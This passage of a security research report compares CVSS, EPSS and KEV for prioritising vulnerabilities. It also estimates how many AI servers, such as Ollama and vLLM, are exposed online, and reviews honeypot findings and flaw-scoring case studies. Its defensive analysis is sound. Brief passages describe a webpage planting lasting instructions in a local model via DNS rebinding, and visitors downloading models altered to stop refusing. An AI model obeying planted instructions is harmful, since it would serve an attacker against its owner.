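Jacobs and colleagues trained version 3 of EPSS on data up to October 2022 and tested it on attacks recorded that December. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* gives a similar comparison for version 4, released in March 2025.

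| Test | Rule | Share of CVEs selected | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | CVSS 7 or above | 58.1% | 82.1% | about 6% |
| December 2022 | CVSS 9.1 or above | about 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| December 2022 | EPSS 0.088 or above | 7.3% | about 82% | about 45% |
| December 2022 | In the KEV catalog | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| Version 4 release, 2025 | CVSS 7 or above | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
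| Version 4 release, 2025 | EPSS, at similar coverage | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

(Two of the efficiencies for 2022, about 6 and about 45 per cent, follow from the published counts.)

Patching every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or above covers most of those that are exploited, but it means patching more than half of all vulnerabilities. In December 2022, 6 per cent of the CVEs selected by this rule had recorded attacks, compared with roughly 4 per cent of all CVEs, so the rule was only slightly better than choosing at random.

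Raising the threshold from 7 to 9.1 cut coverage by more than half and left efficiency almost unchanged. In this test, a Critical flaw was hardly more likely to be attacked than a High one. The older scores that Allodi and Massacci studied did show a difference at the top of the scale, so this result may be specific to CVSS version 3 or to the sensors.

The KEV row shows that the results depend heavily on how a study defines "exploited". The catalog listed 866 flaws when Jacobs and colleagues collected their data, while the sensors recorded attempts to exploit almost 8,000 flaws in one month. Many of those attempts were probably automated probes for old flaws, which CISA might never list.

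These results come from the people who build EPSS, and the training and test data come from the same sensors. A model that had learned to predict what those sensors usually detect would do well on the test even if it missed attacks they can't detect.

### Tests against the KEV catalog

The newest comparison uses CISA's catalog instead of sensor data. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after NVD published it. They ranked the flaws once by CVSS and once by EPSS version 4, assumed a team had time to examine 5 per cent of them, and checked which flaws CISA added to the catalog over the next 180 days.

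| | Published 17 March to 31 December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws compared | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places on each list | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws CISA later listed | 40 | 11 |
| Of those, on the EPSS list | 16 | 3 |
| Of those, on the CVSS list | 5 | 4 |
| Of those, on neither list | 21 | 6 |

A random 5 per cent of the 2025 flaws would have included about two of the 40, so both scores did better than chance that year. EPSS did much better than CVSS in 2025, but the 2026 figures are too small to show which did better. Both lists missed more than half of the flaws that mattered in each period.

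CVSS did badly partly because so many flaws have the same score. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8 for the last 1,678 places on the list. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave those places to the flaws that NVD had published first. The best possible choice would have raised the CVSS total from 5 to 9, still well short of 16. For 2026, the total could have been anywhere from 1 to 5, depending on the choice. A team that sorts its flaws by score and starts at the top therefore works through much of its list in an arbitrary order.

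Most of the CVSS scores came from CNAs and other outside organisations. When Martinuz and Ceravolo discarded those scores, the CVSS list included one listed flaw in 2025 and none in 2026. This dependence matters more now that NIST has decided to stop routinely adding second scores.

The test also leaves out the fastest cases, because it excludes any flaw that CISA had listed by day 30. CISA listed 132 flaws from the 2025 group within about seven months of publication, including 70 within a week and 92 within 30 days. A team that ranked its flaws once a month would have been too late for most of these flaws, whichever score it used.

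In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues compared CVSS and EPSS with SSVC, a decision method that gives an action instead of a number. Their sample was 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024, 13 of them in the KEV catalog. CVSS gave 12 of the 13 a score of 7 or above. EPSS gave nine of them a less than 10 per cent chance of exploitation and had no score for three.

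SSVC's results depended on what the researchers assumed about the affected organisation. When they set the effect on its mission and on public well-being to high, SSVC put all 13 exploited flaws in the most urgent category, compared with eight at the medium setting and none at the low setting. The method should work this way, since the same flaw can matter more to a hospital than to a hobbyist. But SSVC also takes into account whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw, so its success with known exploited flaws doesn't show that it can predict attacks.

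Koscinski and colleagues also checked monthly EPSS scores for all 1,226 flaws then in the catalog. Only 19.9 per cent had reached a probability of 50 per cent before CISA listed them, and 22.4 per cent had no score before then. *FORGE* (2026) cites two other studies that found low or missing EPSS scores at the time of listing.

Koscinski and colleagues use too strict a threshold to conclude from this that EPSS rarely predicts exploitation. Most flaws have very low EPSS probabilities, so a flaw with a modest probability can still rank near the top. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's data, a flaw in the workflow builder n8n was in the top 5 per cent with a probability of only 3.5 per cent. And when CISA lists a flaw at or before publication, as it does if attackers found the flaw first, no score could have predicted the attacks.

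The systems also disagree with one another. Koscinski and colleagues compared the top 100 flaws under CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a fourth index, and found only five on all four lists. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) found similarly wide disagreement among four systems applied to a model of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015. That study measures agreement between scores, so it can't show which system is right.

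Combining the systems may work better than choosing one. In *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025) kept flaws that were in the KEV catalog or had an EPSS probability of at least 8.8 per cent, then dropped those with a CVSS score below 7. Across 28,377 flaws, this method covered 85.6 per cent of those that security companies had reported as exploited and reduced the urgent work by about 95 per cent. The result may be somewhat inflated because the EPSS and KEV records came from a single date, by which time some of the attacks could already have affected the data.

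### Low scores that attackers use

Some exploited flaws score low because they are one step in a longer attack. Alum (2026), in *This week's exploited flaws scored low on CVSS*, reviews the flaws that one security company wrote about in a week of autumn 2026. One flaw, in Ivanti's remote-access software, scored 4.3 because alone it only lets a logged-in user write a file to a predictable place. Attackers combined it with a flaw that bypasses the login and another that gives full control. CVSS rates each flaw separately, so no published score described the whole attack.

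Another exploited flaw that week scored 2.7, while two flaws rated 9.8 had no reported attacks. One week's news is not a representative sample, and attacks on those two might have come later. But the Ivanti case shows how a patching rule based on scores can miss a flaw that attackers exploit.

### AI tools in the catalog

By 19 August 2026, Expel had counted eleven AI-related flaws in the KEV catalog. The table below leaves out the one in Trivy, because Trivy is a security scanner and not an AI tool, and adds the n8n flaw, which isn't on Expel's list.

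| Tool | Flaw | EPSS probability in Expel's review | Added to KEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | CVE-2025-3248 | 100% | 5 May 2025 |
| n8n | CVE-2025-68613 | 98% | 11 March 2026 |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-33017 | almost 100% | 25 March 2026 |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42208 | 89% | 8 May 2026 |
| Langflow | CVE-2025-34291 | 84% | 21 May 2026 |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42271 | 83% | 8 June 2026 |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-55255 | 29% | 7 July 2026 |
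| Langflow | CVE-2026-0770 | 56% | 21 July 2026 |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-9198 | 17% | 5 August 2026 |
| Ray | CVE-2025-62593 | Tool not reviewed | 17 August 2026 |
| MLflow, which tracks machine-learning experiments | CVE-2026-64849 | Tool not reviewed | 19 August 2026 |

eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added more flaws to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities in early September, including flaws in LiteLLM, the workflow tool Kestra and the web framework Starlette.

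The EPSS figures date from Expel's review, after CISA had listed the flaws, so they cannot show whether EPSS predicted the listing. Even so, EPSS gave two of the Langflow flaws probabilities of only 17 and 29 per cent when CISA already knew that attackers were exploiting them. Attacks may have been rare enough that another month without a recorded attempt was likely, or few of the sensors may recognise an attack on Langflow.

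The time from disclosure to listing varies widely. The LiteLLM flaw, rated 9.3, entered the catalog 14 days after the date on OSV's entry. The n8n flaw, published on 19 December 2025, took 82 days. A week after publication, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS probability of 3.5 per cent. By day 30, the EPSS probability had risen to 64 per cent, but NVD had supplied its own CVSS score of 8.8, which removed the flaw from Martinuz and Ceravolo's CVSS list.

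### How often attackers exploit flaws in AI tools

Expel tracks more than 1,250 CVEs in products from 50 AI vendors and puts "actual AI exploitation risk" at 4.2 per cent. The company presents the figure as a correction to alarming headlines.

The figure seems to come from dividing 33 flaws with exploit evidence by the roughly 770 CVEs that Expel tracks for ten of the tools. Nine of the ten tools have exactly three such flaws and Langflow has six, so Expel apparently picked the top few for each tool. In that case, the total of 33 reflects the length of Expel's lists rather than the number of flaws that attackers have used. Expel also counts public demonstration code and EPSS scores as evidence of exploitation, though neither requires an attack.

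A cruder check is to divide Expel's eleven KEV entries by the 1,250 CVEs it tracks, which gives about 0.9 per cent. In December 2022 the KEV catalog contained about 0.5 per cent of all published CVEs. The figures are from different years and the counts are small, but they give no reason to think attackers neglect AI tools.

Expel is still right that attackers have used only a small share of the published flaws, as with other software. This is consistent with reports of very fast attacks, because exploitation can be rare across all flaws and still begin within days for the few that attackers want, as it did for LiteLLM. An owner who takes "4 per cent" as a reason to wait would be wrong about those few flaws.

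### Attacks that nobody records

All these rates leave out attacks that nobody detected. The EPSS sensors mostly work from signatures, so they miss any attack without one. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the sensors are also better at detecting attacks over a network than attacks that start on the machine itself, and most of them sit at the public edge of networks. They would probably not record a malicious model file that a developer downloads and opens in Ollama, or a crafted prompt that reaches a private model server through a chat site.

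EPSS version 4 added data from malware and from software that monitors individual machines, which should help with some of these cases but is less likely to help with a new AI tool that few organisations monitor. In version 3, a maker with fewer than ten CVEs did not have its own variable, so the scores for the first flaws in a new maker's product depended on other variables.

The KEV catalog has different gaps. As Shimizu and Hashimoto explain, CISA lists a flaw only if there is clear evidence of active exploitation and a clear remedy, such as a patch. An exploited flaw that the maker declines to fix could stay off the list. The listing date also shows when CISA acted, which can be later than the first attacks. Attacks on LiteLLM began a week or more before CISA listed the flaw.

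If sensors miss half of the exploited flaws at random, the measured efficiency of every rule is about half its true value, but measured coverage stays roughly the same. If they miss one kind of flaw in particular, such as flaws that need a malicious file, measured coverage will be wrong too. This is more likely for AI tools, and it would make rules that favour network attacks look better than they are.

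### Exploits written by AI

Most of the rates above come from a period when writing a reliable exploit took a skilled person days or weeks. AI models have reduced that effort. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos model in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unclear how much the model helped in practice with finding them.

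Anyone can read the CVE list, but most of the flaws on it have no recorded attacks. One reason may be that exploiting them wasn't worth the effort. If it becomes easier, attackers could use a larger share of these public flaws, and use them sooner.

The sensor data do not yet show such a rise. In *EPSS V5 Is Here*, Empirical Security reports testing EPSS version 5 on data from 4 May 2026 and says a random guess would score about 0.025. If the test used the same measure as Jacobs and colleagues, that score equals the share of flaws that attackers exploit, which would be about 2.5 per cent, compared with roughly 4 per cent in December 2022 and 5 per cent in early 2025. The sensors and the set of CVEs changed between the tests, so the apparent fall may mean little. May 2026 is also early for any effect of Mythos to appear.

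The catalog suggests the opposite for AI tools, since CISA added eight of the eleven flaws in the table after the start of May 2026. But people were also installing more of these tools, researchers were finding more flaws in them, and the listings don't show whether an AI model wrote the exploits.

Developers can adapt prediction models by retraining them. On the May test, where a perfect model would score 1, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514. Empirical Security (2026) says it trained the new version partly "with the Mythos crisis in mind", but in its announcements it does not separate the effect of this from that of other improvements.

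CVSS base scores are not updated in this way. In version 3.1, a flaw that would otherwise score 9.8 scores 8.1 if the attacker must first defeat a memory defence, and that reduction still reflects how hard experts thought this was in 2014 and 2015. If an AI model can now defeat the defence in an afternoon, the 8.1 understates how easily the flaw can be exploited, and an owner who fixes the 9.8s first is relying on a defence that may no longer offer much protection.

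## Internet scans of exposed AI tools

Records of attacks show which flaws attackers use, but not how many copies of a tool they can reach, so researchers estimate that number by scanning the internet. Ollama is the AI tool they have studied most, and published counts of its exposed servers from 2025 and 2026 range from 1,139 to about 300,000.

### How a scan works

A scanner tries to connect to public IP addresses on the ports where a tool normally listens, such as 11434 for Ollama. Many researchers use search engines like Shodan, Censys and FOFA for this step, which probe the internet regularly and store the replies.

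Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched FOFA for 15 AI tools. They identified each tool by a signature, such as the words "Ollama is running" in a server's reply or the title "vLLM" on a page at port 8000. They then tested a sample of the servers to see which would answer requests without a login. Some scans also request a version number and compare it with versions known to be vulnerable.

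The number of addresses or records in a scan can differ from the number of servers. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under one domain name on two addresses, which they attribute to automated hosting that reuses one setup. A home connection's address may also change during a scan that runs for months, and the scan would then count the same server again.

A signature can also match a honeypot, since a good decoy gives the same replies as the real product. Researchers put 19 honeypots online in 2026 for three studies described below.

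Scan results often lack version numbers. Only 9 of the 384 Ollama servers in Hou and colleagues' sample reported one, although 289 listed their models. Even a correct version number may not show whether a server is vulnerable, because Linux distributors often copy a security fix into an older release without changing the main version number. The *Vulnerable HTTP Report* (2021), which the non-profit scanning group Shadowserver sends to network owners, covers hosts that "may have a vulnerability".

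Login tests are hard to interpret. A server that returns nothing useful may require a key, lack the function the scanner requested, or be a different product. A server that answers one request may also refuse another. In the Ollama sample, 75 per cent of servers listed their models but only 57 per cent responded to a request for text.

### How many AI servers are public

The published counts of Ollama servers measure different things. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys, counts every host found at least once in 293 days of scans. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counts only servers that answered without a login. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports on a scan in which the security company Rapid7 read the model lists of open servers.

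Other figures come from Shodan. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, repeats a search that Cisco described in *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers*. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) gives a later Shodan figure and cites a year-long study by Xu and colleagues.

| Count | Date or period | Ollama servers | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | 155,423 | Records in FOFA |
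| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | 175,108 | Hosts found at least once |
| Xu and colleagues, cited by Elzer and colleagues | 362 days | 152,137 | Cumulative total |
| Cisco, cited by insecurestack | September 2025 | 1,139 | Shodan results |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 | Servers with no login |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 | Shodan results |
| Elzer and colleagues | 2026 | Nearly 20,000 | Shodan results |
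| Rapid7, reported by Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 | Open servers |

Two of the three largest counts are cumulative totals from many months of scanning. SentinelLABS saw 36 per cent of its hosts only once, while a core of about 23,000 hosts accounted for roughly three quarters of all observations. That core is about the size of the 2026 Shodan counts. A reasonable estimate for 2026 is therefore 8,000 to 25,000 public Ollama servers at any one time, unless all the smaller scans missed most of the servers.

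The FOFA count is harder to explain, since 80 per cent of the servers in the sample answered. Hou and colleagues report only about 32,000 unencrypted services on port 11434, although Ollama doesn't encrypt its own traffic. Most of the 155,423 records were therefore probably on other ports or behind proxies that added encryption. Some servers may also appear in more than one record.

The rise in Shodan's figures is weak evidence of growth. insecurestack thinks better recognition explains only part of the 22-fold increase. But FOFA had found 155,423 records five months before Cisco found 1,139 servers, so Cisco's search probably missed most of the servers. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports a more believable rate, an increase of more than 60% over nine months across AI tools in general.

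For tools other than Ollama, Hou and colleagues provide the most detailed figures.

| Tool | Services found in FOFA | Sample that answered without a login |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 309 of 384 (80%) |
| Open WebUI, a chat page often used with Ollama | 37,242 | 2 of 381 (0.5%) |
| Jupyter Notebook, a programming environment | 24,531 | 53 of 379 (14%) |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 10 of 362 (3%) |
| Ray Serve | 365 | 1 of 188 (0.5%) |

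The low share for vLLM may mean that most owners set an access key, or that some of the 6,077 were not vLLM servers. A search by page title finds pages meant for a browser, and vLLM mostly serves other programs. Ray Serve is only the part of Ray that serves models, so the count leaves out Ray's management interface, which attackers used in the ShadowRay campaign.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a Mysterium VPN scan that seems to contradict these low shares. The scan found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2 per cent of which had an HTTP authentication gate. The other 98 per cent were not necessarily open, because a service can show its front page to anyone but require a password or key to use it.

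Few scans report how many servers run a vulnerable version. LeakIX found that roughly 1,000 of the 12,269 Ollama servers in its scan, or 8 per cent, ran versions affected by CVE-2024-37032, a flaw that can give an attacker full control.

### The 300,000 servers of "Bleeding Llama"

In May 2026, ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) warned of a new flaw in Ollama, CVE-2026-7482 (Bleeding Llama). A crafted model file can make the server leak parts of its memory, which may contain users' prompts and access keys. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.1 and affects versions before 0.17.1.

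The number comes from Cyera, the security company that found the flaw. Its technical report, *Bleeding Llama* (2026), says there are "roughly 300,000 exposed servers on the internet", and its shorter advisory lists about 300,000 "internet-facing instances". Neither document cites a scan or search engine for the count or gives a date for it.

So many servers were probably not reachable at once. Insecurestack's Shodan search the month before found just over 25,000 Ollama servers worldwide, and Cyera itself recommends Shodan to owners who want to check their own networks. Hou and colleagues' total of 320,102 is close to Cyera's number, but it covers all 15 tools, and Cyera doesn't cite it.

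Cyera says the servers were open to anyone, but it bases this on Ollama's default settings and reports no test of its own. Ollama does have no login by default. Cyera also says that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default, which is wrong for an ordinary installation, as both SentinelLABS and Cornelißen explain. Based on Hou and colleagues' sample, most of the public servers probably did lack a login.

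Cyera does not report checking any versions either. Ollama had shared a proposed fix with the company on 25 February, more than two months before the CVE record appeared on 1 May, so some owners may already have had a fixed version. Part of the delay was in getting a CVE identifier. Cyera asked MITRE, which runs the CVE Program, for one on 2 March, had not received it by late April, and then turned to Echo, another CNA. Until the record appeared, scanners that rely on CVE records could not have warned owners about the vulnerability.

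The figure of 300,000 is therefore an unexplained estimate of public servers, not a count of vulnerable ones. In the summary of its technical report, Cyera more carefully describes the flaw as "potentially impacting" that many. The number of vulnerable servers is unknown, but the share is probably higher than LeakIX's 8 per cent for the 2024 flaw, because owners had had much longer to install that fix.

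### How settings publish a service

An owner can accidentally expose Ollama to the internet, especially with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Ollama's example Docker command includes "-p 11434:11434", which connects port 11434 on the machine to the same port in the container. Unless the owner puts 127.0.0.1 in front of the port numbers, Docker accepts connections to that port from other machines.

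A firewall may not protect a tool that runs in Docker. Many owners of Linux servers block ports with the firewall tool ufw, but Docker routes traffic to its containers around ufw's rules. An owner who checks ufw will see the port listed as blocked even though strangers can still connect. Cornelißen recommends testing from a different network, such as a phone's mobile connection. Binding the port to 127.0.0.1 solves the problem on current versions of Docker, but before version 28.0.0, other machines on the same local network segment could sometimes still reach the port.

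Remote access through a proxy or tunnel has a similar trap, because the examples in Ollama's instructions forward traffic without adding a login.

Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, argue that exposure is a predictable result of designing software for trusted networks, not just of carelessness. Ollama's documented setup for several users makes it listen on every network interface, and Ray's developers expected a firewall to protect a dashboard that had no login. Both tools are left unprotected if the operator doesn't add the missing safeguards.

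LeakIX blames Ollama's maintainers. Users have asked for a built-in login since October 2023, and in September 2024 the project's founder turned down working code for one and recommended a proxy instead. The maintainers' reason is that people use many different login systems, which existing proxies already handle. LeakIX calls this negligence and compares Ollama with the database Redis, which began refusing outside connections by default in 2016, after attackers had broken into thousands of servers.

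The scan found 12,269 open servers, so many owners don't follow the advice to add a proxy. It can't measure what share of owners ignore the advice, because a scan for open servers leaves out everyone who added one. The missing login now has its own CVE record, CVE-2025-63389, which Elzer and colleagues cite. Someone therefore judged this default to be a vulnerability, although the maintainers treat it as a design choice.

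### What visitors to decoy servers tried to do

Honeypots show what happens to an AI server once it is exposed to the internet. Hammouchi and Lenzini ran one machine that imitated 14 kinds of service, and Elzer and colleagues ran four fake Ollama servers. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that posed as LiteLLM, vLLM or Ollama.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Requests | Source addresses |
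|---|---|---|---|
| Hammouchi and Lenzini | Eight weeks, May to July | 24,192 | 2,342 |
| Elzer and colleagues | 29 June to 20 September | 290,887 | 2,793 |
| Lenhard | Four weeks from late October | 426,832 | 11,312 |

Requests for model lists, versions and similar information made up 79 per cent of the traffic in Elzer and colleagues' study and 76.5 per cent in Lenhard's. Many visitors were harmless, since Shodan and Censys have to make the same requests to build their indexes. The totals are also a poor measure of the number of attackers, since one address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of the traffic that Elzer and colleagues recorded.

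Visitors who went further often tested whether a real model was running. In Elzer and colleagues' study, about 60 per cent of the requests to the main text-generation function were arithmetic problems, such as seven times eight. Lenhard's decoys received a riddle about sheep, with different numbers each time so that a stored answer would be wrong. Such tests expose many decoys, so the most careful attackers may have left before revealing what they wanted.

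Some visitors wanted to use a model or the computer running it. Elzer and colleagues recorded 3,832 requests to download models, 501 of them for models altered to no longer refuse harmful requests. Other visitors tried to mine cryptocurrency. In Lenhard's study, some tried to replace the model on the server, which would let them choose the answers the owner's programs receive.

Others were looking for credentials. Hammouchi and Lenzini's fake LiteLLM gateway received 601 requests from three addresses, each carrying a program designed to search about 80 named settings for credentials to OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud and other services. A second version, which could search more cloud systems, arrived three days after the first. The decoy never ran the program, so the study doesn't show how often the senders succeed elsewhere.

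Rapid7's scan suggests that visitors behave much the same way on real servers. The model lists on 4,209 of the 7,675 open Ollama servers (54.8 per cent) contained traces of strangers, such as test entries or models from unfamiliar addresses. The entries on 55 servers included coded paths to password files and other secrets. This doesn't prove that anyone read those files, because Rapid7 didn't know which versions the servers were running.

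Much of this activity doesn't depend on a software flaw. Listing models, running prompts and downloading new models are normal functions of Ollama, and anyone who can reach a server without a login can use them. An owner could install every security update immediately and still have strangers using the server.

Lenhard concludes that scanners find an open AI server "within minutes", but the first malicious request to the decoys took up to five hours to arrive. Hammouchi and Lenzini also report a delay of hours. An owner who opens a server for just an afternoon's test should therefore expect unsolicited requests.

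### What scans miss

Internet scans cover only services that accept connections from outside, so a vLLM server on a private subnet appears in none of these counts.

Scans also miss an Ollama server that only its own computer can reach, but an attacker may still reach it through a browser on that computer. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a case involving an NVIDIA tool that can use Ollama on a Windows computer. A web page could plant lasting instructions in the local model through DNS rebinding, which tricks a browser into treating a local server as part of a website.

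Scans also can't detect whether outsiders' input can reach a server indirectly. For the company with the chat site, a scanner would find the website but not the vLLM server that processes customers' video links. Organisations that move their servers to a private network drop out of the counts, even if malicious input can still reach those servers this way.

The counts also give a test server the same weight as a gateway that holds many keys, although the difference matters to attackers. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, a Microsoft analysis (Gund and Maniath, 2026), describes attacks on exposed AI systems that include credential theft and cryptomining. Scanners can detect only hints of a server's value. SentinelLABS found that 48 per cent of Ollama hosts advertised tool calling and describes the most persistent ones as "configured for action". But the tool-calling label means only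 that a model can request the use of tools, and the owner may not have connected any.

Rapid7's results have the same limit, because it sent no prompts to the open servers it found. Of those servers, 79 per cent listed a model that runs in Ollama's paid cloud, so strangers could run up costs if the server was signed in to the owner's account. Models that help search documents appeared on 28 per cent, and Rapid7 suspected that many of those servers were connected to internal files. It couldn't tell which accounts were active or what the files contained without using the servers, which it didn't have the owners' permission to do.

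## Case reports of AI flaws whose rating and exposure differed

Advisories and attack reports for some flaws in vLLM, Ray and LMDeploy describe what an attacker needed to exploit them, which a scan that counts servers can't show. The flaws' published scores range from 7.5 to 10, and an attacker tried to exploit the lowest-scored one within 13 hours of its advisory.

### vLLM's PyNcclPipe flaw

A language model stores intermediate results from processing a prompt in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid repeating the work for every new word. An operator who runs vLLM on several machines can transfer this cache between them. PyNcclPipe, one optional feature for this, unpacked incoming messages with pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads. Someone who could connect to its port could therefore take over the server.

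vLLM's developers intended the port for a private network. Operators entered the private address in a setting called "--kv-ip", but the port opened on every network connection the machine had. This behaviour came from a component of PyTorch. According to GitLab's copy of the advisory, PyTorch's developers received a private report about it and decided that it was intentional. vLLM's developers then wrote a workaround, which they released in version 0.8.5.

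GitHub published the CVE record, MITRE's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via PyNcclPipe Communication Service* (2025), on 20 May 2025. GitHub rated the flaw 9.8, choosing the most severe value for every metric except Scope, which it left Unchanged. Red Hat's page for the flaw, *CVE-2025-47277*, gives 7.5 because Red Hat chose Adjacent instead of Network for the attack vector and High instead of Low for the attack complexity. Readers can use the version 3.1 equations to calculate how much each choice affects the score.

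| Attack Vector | Attack Complexity | Impact | Exploitability | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Low | 5.87 | 3.89 | 9.8 | Critical |
| Adjacent | Low | 5.87 | 2.84 | 8.8 | High |
| Network | High | 5.87 | 2.22 | 8.1 | High |
| Adjacent | High | 5.87 | 1.62 | 7.5 | High |

Red Hat also rates the flaw "Moderate" overall, although a CVSS score of 7.5 counts as High. An owner looking up the flaw could therefore find it rated Critical, High or Moderate.

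### Which score the rules favour

For vLLM itself, the rules support a score of 9.8. The *CVSS v3.1 Base Score Calculator* reproduces the definition of Adjacent, which covers attacks that the protocol limits to a neighbouring network and attacks from within a secure or otherwise limited administrative zone. PyNcclPipe's port uses ordinary internet protocols, which can cross routers, so the first part does not apply. Red Hat has a better argument under the second part, since vLLM's documentation tells operators to keep this traffic on a secured network. But the main way for operators to do that was the address setting, and the flaw was that this setting didn't work.

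The High rating for attack complexity is harder to defend. Red Hat's reasons include the "niche configuration" that the attack needs. The CVSS 3.0 definition mentioned certain configuration settings, but FIRST (2019) removed those words from version 3.1, so only an unreasonable configuration would support Red Hat's rating. Turning on a documented feature and filling in its address setting seems reasonable, even though Red Hat calls the feature experimental and advises against using it in production.

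Red Hat has a stronger case when it scores its own products, because FIRST wants each product that contains a vulnerable component to have its own score. Red Hat's products keep the machines running vLLM on an isolated network by default and leave the multi-machine features off. Customers can change both settings, so the score shouldn't be 0, but Adjacent fairly describes the product as shipped. With Adjacent and Low complexity, the score would be 8.8.

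### Four conditions behind one score

Red Hat's security bulletin, Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025), is more useful to an owner than either score. It lists four conditions, all of which have to be true before the flaw affects a deployment:

- The server runs vLLM's older V0 engine, which stopped being the default in version 0.8.0.
- It runs a version from 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 with PyNcclPipe turned on.
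- The machine is connected to some other network as well as the isolated one.
- The operator relies on "--kv-ip" to keep out traffic from untrusted networks.

Because of the last condition, the flaw affected operators who relied on the setting to restrict access. Operators who blocked the port with a firewall instead were safe.

Suppose the company with the chat site runs vLLM 0.8.3 on a single machine. Its scanner would show "9.8 Critical", although PyNcclPipe is off and no attacker could use the flaw. A second company, with two servers that share a cache and have public addresses, would see the same alert, but anyone on the internet could take over its servers. The description in the CVE record distinguishes the two cases by stating that the flaw "ONLY impacts" the PyNcclPipe feature with the V0 engine.

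There is no sign that attackers have used the flaw. On the day GitHub published the record, CISA reported no known exploitation but judged that an attacker could automate the attack and gain total control. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025) shows an EPSS probability below 1 per cent and no KEV listing. This is weak evidence of safety, because the sensors behind EPSS would probably miss an attack on traffic between two model servers.

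### The same pattern in Mooncake

vLLM can also share its cache through a separate system called Mooncake, and that integration had much the same flaw. MITRE's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025) is the record for CVE-2025-32444, which GitHub published three weeks before the PyNcclPipe one. It describes pickle messages, a port that listened on every network connection, and the same range of vulnerable versions. Servers that don't use Mooncake are not vulnerable. GitHub scored it 10.0, the maximum, because it also chose Changed for Scope. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) lists a second published score of 9.8, with Scope Unchanged.

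An even earlier flaw in the same integration, CVE-2025-29783, has a third combination of values, recorded in MITRE's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025). The table compares the values GitHub chose in the three records.

| Flaw | Published in 2025 | Attack Vector | Privileges Required | Scope | Score in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-29783 (Mooncake) | 19 March | Adjacent | Low | Changed | 9.1 |
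| CVE-2025-32444 (Mooncake) | 30 April | Network | None | Changed | 10.0 |
| CVE-2025-47277 (PyNcclPipe) | 20 May | Network | None | Unchanged | 9.8 |

(The equation gives 9.0 for the first vector, so the 9.1 is probably a rounding error.)

All three flaws let someone who can reach a cache-sharing port run code on the server, so the differences in these values are hard to justify from the descriptions. GitHub's values in March meant an attacker had to be on a nearby network and hold an ordinary account, but its April values for a similar flaw in the same feature meant the attacker could be anywhere and needed no account. All three scores are Critical, so anyone who reads only the label will miss the disagreement.

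Red Hat's ratings varied more. It scored the April flaw 10.0 and argued that a port open on every interface makes the attack easy, "far exceeding the risk level of a moderate issue", according to a copy of its statement in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025). The PyNcclPipe port was also open on every interface, yet Red Hat rated that flaw Moderate. One possible reason is that Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI does not include Mooncake, so Red Hat was scoring other people's installations in April and its own products in May. A reader who sees Red Hat's 7.5 next to GitHub's 9.8 cannot easily tell that the two scores may describe different things.

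### ShadowRay and the missing login

Ray's job interface lets users send programs to a cluster to run. For years it had no login, so anyone who could connect to port 8265, the port Ray's dashboard uses, could run any program on the cluster. In late 2023, researchers from several groups reported this and four other flaws to Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. TechTarget reported that Anyscale fixed the other four in version 2.8.1 but disputed the missing login, CVE-2023-48022, saying it was a feature and needed no fix.

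The flaw has a score of 9.8, with the same eight values that GitHub chose for PyNcclPipe.

Anyscale argues that Ray is meant to run code. Its documentation tells users to enforce security outside the cluster and to run Ray only on a safe network with trusted code. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Ray framework flaw exploited for hackers to breach servers*, the company calls the missing login "a long-standing design decision" and says it planned to offer one later as an additional layer of defence. Anyscale also said that adding a login was complicated and might break existing installations.

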